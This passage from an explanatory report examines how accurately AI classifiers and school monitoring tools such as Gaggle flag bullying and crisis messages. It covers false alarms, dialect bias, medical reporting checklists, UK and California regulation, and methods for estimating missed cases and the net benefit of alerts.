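The model also rated its certainty, and the 32% counts even its "possibly safe" answers as flags. The researchers later reviewed some of the conversations it had rated "absolutely unsafe", chosen at random from each game and age group. They agreed with 51 of the 60 (85%) that it had linked to bullying or harassment. They knew the model had made this link, so 85% may be too high, but a stricter threshold clearly helped. The study doesn't show how much bullying the stricter threshold missed.

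Results for live-stream chat are similar. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested two language models on the chat of two Twitch streamers. The models detected 81% to 90% of the toxic messages, but only 25% to 37% of the messages they flagged were toxic. The paper attributes the false alarms to the models' lack of context about each community's habits.

### Jokes, reclaimed words and dialect

Insults between friends are not always bullying. Van Hee and colleagues' annotators marked the word "bitches" in "hi bitches, in for a movie?" as an insult but did not count the post as bullying. Ziems and colleagues cite a study of Instagram in which only 30% of posts with profanity in the comments involved bullying. The most negative comments in that study were often about politics or sport, or passed between friends. A classifier that relies on rude words will make most of its mistakes in conversations like these,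 which are common among teenagers.

Some groups also use slurs among themselves without hostility, which researchers call reclaiming a word. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators judged 15.5% of posts containing such slurs harmful if the writer belonged to the group, and 82.4% if the writer didn't. Software that has only the text can't tell whether the writer belongs to the group, and all the models in the study wrongly flagged the great majority of reclaimed uses.

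*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a safety filter, flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs and nearly every hostile one. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so a flag on a post with one of these words barely helps distinguish hostile posts from reclaimed uses. WildGuard is designed to check requests to chatbots, and these were ordinary posts, so a filter designed for social media might do better. Instructions can also cause false alarms. Kaushik and Hasan's prompt to their model listed "talking about gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" as clearly unsafe.

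A writer's dialect can also affect the rate of false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises 2019 research that found classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans. If GPT-4.1's false positive rate were twice as high for pupils who write this way, and 5% of posts in each group were bullying, PPV would be 37% for them and 54% for everyone else.

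Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that a popular toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. The number of extra false flags this causes depends on the score at which a system flags a message.

Part of the bias comes from the people who label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a test also uses their labels as the reference standard, it will count some false alarms as correct, and the classifier will look fairer than it is.

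### What a wrong flag costs

Some platforms, including Instagram and Twitter, have responded to a flag by asking the writer to reconsider before posting. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico tested Twitter's version in a randomised experiment, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Users who got the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Two of the three authors worked at Twitter. According to company results reported by MediaPost, people who saw the prompt cancelled 9% of their replies, revised 22% and sent 69% unchanged.

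The 31% who changed something and the much smaller 6% measure different things. The 31% covers only replies that set off a prompt, and a revised reply can still be offensive. The 6% covers all the offensive tweets that people posted, including later ones, and MediaPost reports that the prompt also changed how people wrote future posts. A reply sent unchanged isn't necessarily a failure either, since the software may have flagged it wrongly. Neither report includes figures on how often that happened.

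A prompt takes the writer a few seconds, so a low PPV can be tolerable. Suppose a site used GPT-4.1 to screen 10,000 comments, 1% of them bullying, and prompted the writers of those it flagged. If 31% of the prompted writers changed or dropped their comment, the prompts would affect 26 bullying comments and 117 harmless ones. Many people would probably accept that, although jokes, reclaimed words and dialect would be affected more often than other harmless writing. The number of harmless comments affected is likely to be lower than 117, since people who know they are joking have less reason to change or drop their comment.

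Roblox's filter replaces words with hash marks. In Kaushik and Hasan's recordings, it had masked something in 88,273 of about two million lines, or 4.3%. Among the harmful messages that got through, the researchers found that players who had been masked before often split words across lines or changed the spelling. They didn't count how many of the masked lines were harmless. False alarms would matter less here than in a system that sends alerts, because a wrong mask spoils only one sentence in a game.

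Reporting a flag to a school is different, because an adult then has to question a child. School monitoring products such as Gaggle include bullying among their categories, but the published records from Lawrence don't show how many bullying alerts were correct. In the example above, reporting every flag would send the school 378 wrong accusations and 84 correct ones.

A school might reasonably want 90% of flags to be correct before it suspends pupils over them. If 1% of comments were bullying and the software still found 84% of it, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%, about one-fortieth of GPT-4.1's. Even if the software reached 90%, nobody could confirm it using labels that a second annotator would reject four times in ten. Before suspending anyone, staff would still have to read the whole exchange, ask both pupils what had happened before it, and find out who started it.

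## How the evaluations should be reported

No school district, platform or chatbot company described so far has published both how many of its alerts were right and how many children in danger it missed. Medical studies of diagnostic tests and prediction models had the same kind of gaps, so researchers agreed on checklists of what a study must report. A school board judging an alert system could take most of its questions from those checklists.

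### Checklists from medicine

STARD is a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's results with a reference standard. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* requires researchers to include a table of test results against the reference standard, like the four-cell table in the 10,000-student example, and to give confidence intervals for their accuracy figures. They must also say how they dealt with unclear results, whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, and whether the test harmed anyone.

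Another STARD item is whether the people who applied the reference standard already knew the test result. School officials who judge an alert always know that the software flagged the student. That knowledge can bias them toward seeing danger in an ordinary poem if they are worried, or toward dismissing a real plea for help if they are tired of alerts.

STARD-AI, the AI version of the STARD reporting guideline, came out in September 2025 (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It has 40 items, 14 of them new (*AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*).

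STARD suits software that detects a danger already present in a message, but TRIPOD+AI fits better when software predicts what a student will do later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for studies of prediction models. Researchers must define the outcome and the period it covers, explain how they chose the threshold, and report performance in important subgroups. If judging the outcome takes interpretation, they must describe the judges' qualifications. They must also say when they don't know something the checklist covers. This last rule may be the most useful one for child safety, because a vendor can leave a figure out of its brochure.

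The DECIDE-AI guideline covers a new system's first small-scale use with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Researchers who follow it report how often staff disagreed with the system and why, how the staff's routine changed, every modification to the software during the study, and any harm, including indirect harm. Lawrence's first months with Gaggle, when untrained staff received alerts at night, would have suited such a study.

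Researchers often don't follow these checklists. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 studies of AI for diagnosing glaucoma against DECIDE-AI. On average, the studies covered 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. The nine studies published in the months after DECIDE-AI came out averaged 8.4 of 28 points, about the same as the 8.2 averaged by the nine published before it. Some of the later researchers had probably finished their work before they could have seen the checklist. None of the 19 studies mentioned it.

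A complete report can still describe a bad system, and Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, not a measure of a study's quality.

### What regulators require

In June 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposed that some platforms use "proactive technology", software that looks for harmful content without waiting for a user's report. The targets included grooming, new images of child sexual abuse, and content that illegally encourages suicide. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article by the lawyer Graham Smith, quotes the draft accuracy criteria. A company would have to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account:

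- how common the harmful content is on its service
- what proportion of the detected content is a false positive
- how well its systems identify false positives
- for abuse images and grooming, the importance of not sending false reports to the police.

People would also have to review "an appropriate proportion" of what the software detects, starting with the items most likely to be false positives.

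These criteria cover the right quantities, since the proportion of detected content that is a false positive is one minus PPV. Smith objects that the criteria include no numbers. Two similar companies could choose very different error rates, and a user could not predict which lawful posts would be removed. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

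The rule on human review has another weakness. If reviewers read only the low-confidence flags, the company never learns how often its high-confidence flags are wrong. It would also need to review a random sample of the high-confidence flags.

Ofcom published its decisions on 16 November 2026. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that, once the measures have passed through Parliament, certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. Its main measure against grooming is meant to keep strangers from contacting children. In spring 2027, Ofcom will consult on proactive technology for a broader range of harms.

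Ofcom advised the government in May 2026 on minimum accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorism and child abuse. It favoured accrediting tools through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The Secretary of State must approve the standards before anyone can accredit a tool, as Ofcom explains in its plan for carrying out the law.

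California comes closest to making chatbot companies publish counts. As enacted in October 2025, its SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. These counts will have the same weakness as the districts' alert counts, and they won't include the alerts that OpenAI and Meta send to parents.

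The standard form in the EU's July 2026 regulation is closer to what parents and schools need, but it does not apply to school software.

### What counts as a correct alert

A useful report starts by naming one target and a time window, such as a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the software looks for several dangers, the report needs separate results for each, which Lawrence's total did not provide.

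An evaluation should also specify whether its PPV is per message, per conversation or per student, because the same software has a different PPV for each. It should report the number of items scanned, the number of alerts and the number of different students those alerts concerned.

The reference standard needs the most care. Whoever decides whether an alert was right should follow a written rule, and the report should print that rule. The rule should allow three verdicts (right, wrong and unclear), since some alerts will remain unclear after a student denies everything. The Irish police figures, for example, would give a PPV between 20% and 89%, depending on whether unclear alerts are counted as wrong or right.

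A district could check officials' judgement by having a second person review a sample of alerts mixed with unflagged messages, without being told which are which. How often the second person agrees with the officials would show how far to trust the published PPV.

The report should also give the threshold, or at least the settings and categories in use, with the date of every change. If a district turns off a category in March, its autumn and spring figures come from different systems.

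Huang and colleagues also report how large false detections are compared with real ones, which even careful researchers tend to omit. In their financial data, false price jumps averaged 59% of the size of real ones. The equivalent for a school is PPV at each severity level, because one false alert that wakes a family at night can do more damage than twenty that wait in an inbox.

### Accuracy, workload and consequences

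Sensitivity and specificity both need confidence intervals, which usually differ greatly in width. In the 10,000-student example, the software found 18 of 20 students in crisis, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. The interval for specificity is only 94.6% to 95.4%, because it is based on the 9,980 students who were not in crisis. A vendor that advertises "90% sensitivity" from a test with 20 real cases has only a rough estimate of how many children its software will miss.

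Evaluations should report PPV at several base rates, so that each district can find the one closest to its own. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, PPV is 0.9% if one student in 2,000 is in crisis, 3.5% at one in 500, 15% at one in 100 and 49% at one in 20.

Staff need the same information expressed as a workload. A PPV of 3.5% means about 29 alerts for every true case. If ten counsellors shared the district's 517 weekly alerts, each would get about 52, of which fewer than two would be true. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them would take each counsellor about 26 hours a week.

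Response time should run from the child's message until an adult speaks to the child. Ofcom, in its technical annexes on testing such tools, defines latency as the time the software takes to process one item, so an alert that nobody reads all weekend can have a latency of a fraction of a second. Medians can hide long waits, as they did on the children's ward, so a report should also give response times for the slowest tenth of alerts, and separate figures for nights, weekends and holidays.

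Results by group should include the false positive rate as well as PPV, because PPV varies with each group's base rate, as it did for girls and boys. The false positive rate directly measures how often the software flags innocent students in each group.

Finally, evaluations should report what happened to the people flagged. RAND advises schools to track the outcomes of alerts, including police involvement, discipline and false positives, according to District Administration, a magazine for school leaders. A district could count outcomes separately for true and false alerts, using a short list such as no action, a conversation, a call to parents, a referral, a punishment, a police visit or an involuntary examination. Ho and colleagues similarly propose that evaluations of systems for detecting video-call fraud report the share of attacks prevented alongside the share of legitimate calls that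 went ahead uninterrupted, because a system that interrupted every call would prevent every attack.

### Estimating the missed cases

To measure sensitivity, someone has to look for real cases that the system did not flag. Reading a sample of unflagged messages finds very few of them because real cases are so rare. Suppose 5 messages in 10,000 are true cases, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thinking, and the system catches 90% of them. Then 10,000 unflagged messages would contain, on average, about half a missed case. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 28 hours, with a 61% chance of finding no missed cases.

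Finding no missed cases in a random sample of messages is weak evidence that there are none. If the true rate of missed cases is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random messages is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. An evaluator who finds none in *n* messages can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

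If a review of 10,000 unflagged messages finds no missed cases, the upper limit is 3 missed cases per 10,000. The software caught 4.5 per 10,000, so its sensitivity could be as low as 4.5 ÷ 7.5, or 60%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that the review found no missed cases even if its system missed two in five cases.

The rule also assumes that the checks are independent and that the reader recognises every real case. Ten thousand messages from a hundred students provide far fewer than 10,000 independent checks. If readers recognise only 70% of real cases, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 4.3/*n*.

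Sampling mostly from the messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose a system scans a million messages, 500 of which are real cases, and misses 50 of them. Suppose 40 of the missed cases are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 990,000 or so. The table compares two ways of choosing 2,000 messages to read.

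| Sample | Missed cases it would find, on average |
|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from all unflagged messages | 0.1 |
| 1,000 from the high-scoring 10,000 and 1,000 from the rest | 4.0 |

The readers saw a tenth of the high-scoring messages, so each case in that sample represents ten. The four cases therefore imply about 40 missed cases, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 100. Since the software caught 450, its sensitivity is probably no higher than about 92%.

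This method can't show how much lower it might be. The readers also found no real cases in 1,000 of the low-scoring messages, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all low-scoring messages, or nearly 3,000, could still be real cases. These would include messages from children who write indirectly or in a language the classifier handles badly, and reading more high-scoring messages would not find them.

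A district therefore also has to start from cases it learned about in some other way. Over a year, it could list students who told a teacher they were suicidal or went to hospital after an attempt, leaving out anyone it learned about through an alert. It could then check which of them the software had flagged in the weeks before. If the software had flagged 12 of 30, the estimate would be 40%, with an interval from about 25% to 58%. Some of the other 18 may have written nothing on a school account. They count as misses if the district is measuring what share of its students in danger the system finds, but not if it is measuring how well the classifier reads text. The district should report which it measured.

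### How many false alarms is one child worth?

A more sensitive system nearly always sends more false alarms, so accuracy figures alone don't show which system is better. One way to combine them is *net benefit*, the measure behind decision curve analysis, which Collins and colleagues give as an example of how to assess a model's clinical usefulness. The formula is:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

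TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones, and *n* the number of people examined. The threshold *p* is the lowest probability of danger at which an alert is worth sending, and choosing it is a value judgement.

Suppose a counsellor wants an alert about a student only if the chance that the student is in crisis is at least 2%. At exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 alerts would be false, and the counsellor thinks these alerts are only just worth sending. The benefit of one true alert must therefore equal the harm of 49 false ones. That is why the formula multiplies false alerts by *p*/(1 − *p*), here 1/49, before subtracting them.

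In the district of 10,000 students, with 18 true alerts and 499 false ones, the net benefit at a *p* of 2% is 18 − 499/49, or 7.8, which is equivalent to 7.8 true alerts with no false ones. At a *p* of 5%, one true alert is worth 19 false ones, and the net benefit is 18 − 499/19, or −8.3, so the district would be better off without the software. Net benefit changes sign where *p* equals PPV, which here is 3.5%.

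People who mainly fear missing a child set *p* low. They argue that a death is irreversible, while an unnecessary conversation takes half an hour and causes some embarrassment. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* takes this view of the worst harms, saying that "vigilance rather than precision is the appropriate standard". It currently sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis and states no limit on false alarms.

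People who mainly fear false accusations set *p* high. The girl arrested in Tennessee and the father whom Google reported lost far more than half an hour, and neither had agreed to be harmed for other children's safety. Smith argues that relatively few false positives are enough for automated scanning to interfere disproportionately with lawful speech. Some students who are never flagged also write less freely, and the formula leaves out that harm.

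The two sides disagree less than they seem to if the district can change the threshold. The next table shows net benefit per 10,000 students, measured in true alerts, using the bell curves from the 10,000-student example.

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 499 | 15.5 | 7.8 | −8.3 | −107 |
| 99% | 14.5 | 100 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 9.3 | −10.4 |
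| 99.9% | 8.7 | 10 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

People with a *p* of 2% and 5% would disagree about whether the original software is worth having, but both would choose the 99% setting from these three. The loosest setting is best only for people who would accept more than about 115 false alarms for one more true alert. Requiring 95% sensitivity without limiting false alarms can lead to a poor choice even by cautious people's standards. In this district, it would produce 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and net benefit would be slightly negative at a *p* of 2%. The same rule makes more sense for a chatbot that only displays a hotline number, because a false alarm then does the user almost no harm.

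As that example suggests, *p* depends on the response. If a district wants a PPV of at least 50% before it sends police to a house, none of the settings in the table is good enough.

It also depends on how much a true alert helps, which is a question of fact. If the counsellor with a *p* of 2% learned that half of the true alerts led to no help, the value of a true alert would halve, and *p* would rise to 3.9%. That is above the 3.5% PPV, so the original setting would no longer be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much true alerts from school software help, so both sides are partly guessing.

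A district should choose *p* for each kind of response before it sees the results, and publish it. RAND recommends involving parents, health care providers and other community members in deciding how a school acts on alerts, and they could help choose *p* too. Publishing *p* would also partly answer Smith's complaint about Ofcom's criteria, because users could see how a company weighs their posts against the harm it is trying to prevent.

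### A reporting table, filled in for Lawrence

Any district or company could fill in the form in the table's middle column. The right-hand column shows what the public knows about Lawrence's ten months of Gaggle alerts.

| Item | What to report | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Product, version, settings, dates of changes | Gaggle; version and dates unknown |
| Target | Each danger separately | Self-harm, violence, drugs, pornography and others, counted together |
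| Time window | Period in which the danger must occur | Unknown |
| Amount scanned | Messages, files and searches | Unknown |
| Alerts | Number of alerts and of different students | Over 1,200 alerts; students unknown |
| Threshold | Score or rule that triggers a flag | Unknown |
| Human review | Flags reviewed and flags dismissed | Gaggle's staff reviewed flags; number dismissed unknown |
| Reference standard | Who judged, by what rule | School officials; rule unknown |
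| Base rate | Share of true cases, and its source | Unknown |
| Sensitivity | Estimate, interval and method | Unknown |
| Specificity | Estimate and interval | Unknown |
| PPV | Estimate and interval, by severity | About 33% (31% to 36%); severity unknown |
| Alerts per true alert | One divided by PPV | About 3 |
| Alerts per staff member | Average week and worst week | Unknown |
| Response time | Message to conversation, median and slowest tenth | Unknown |
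| Results by group | False positive rate and PPV | Unknown |
| What happened to those flagged | Number of each outcome, for true and false alerts | Some reports of lives saved; no counts |
| Value of *p* | One for each response | Unknown |

The interval for PPV allows only for chance. Doubts about what officials counted as a non-issue could move the figure much further.

Ten of the 18 entries are entirely unknown, and the district could have filled in several of them without Gaggle's help. The district knows which staff members received alerts, and it could work out response times and results by group from its own records. Gaggle would have to supply the threshold and the amount of material it scanned. The number of false alerts is already public, so anyone who knew the amount scanned could estimate specificity. Measuring the base rate and sensitivity would require a study of the kind described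 above. The district only has to choose the time window and *p*.

### What vendors might object

Vendors' usual reason for not publishing is commercial secrecy, and Gaggle cited its intellectual property in Lawrence. But an error rate doesn't reveal how a classifier works. TRIPOD+AI allows authors to describe their code as proprietary but still requires them to report how well the model performs.

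If only one vendor published its figures, and they showed that two-thirds of its alerts were false, it might lose contracts to a competitor with a worse record. Districts could prevent this by requiring the same table from every bidder, with PPV calculated at the same set of base rates. Without shared base rates, a vendor whose customers have more troubled students would look more accurate than it is.

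Privacy is a stronger objection. The totals in the table don't identify anyone if the district omits very small numbers, such as a single police visit in a small school. Estimating sensitivity is more intrusive, because someone has to read private messages from children who haven't been singled out for any reason. A vendor can reasonably refuse to let its own staff do that. Reviewers could work on copies without names, while a counsellor keeps the key in case a message shows that a child is in danger. The district could also ask families for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The intrusion is real, but it is hard to accept as an objection from a company that already scans all of those messages.

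Some vendors could also argue that offenders would use the figures to avoid detection. This is a serious concern for grooming, where adults have a strong reason to learn what triggers a flag. Publishing a list of phrases, an exact threshold or the tactics a detector misses most often could help them, but publishing an overall sensitivity of 60% would not, because it doesn't show which messages the detector misses. The concern is weaker for suicide alerts, because most students in crisis aren't trying to avoid detection, and those who are can already write on their own phones.

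Independent auditors could see the details that are too risky to publish, as in the accreditation Ofcom recommends. But a parent told only that a tool passed an audit wouldn't know how often its alerts are right, so the overall error rates should be public even if the threshold is not.
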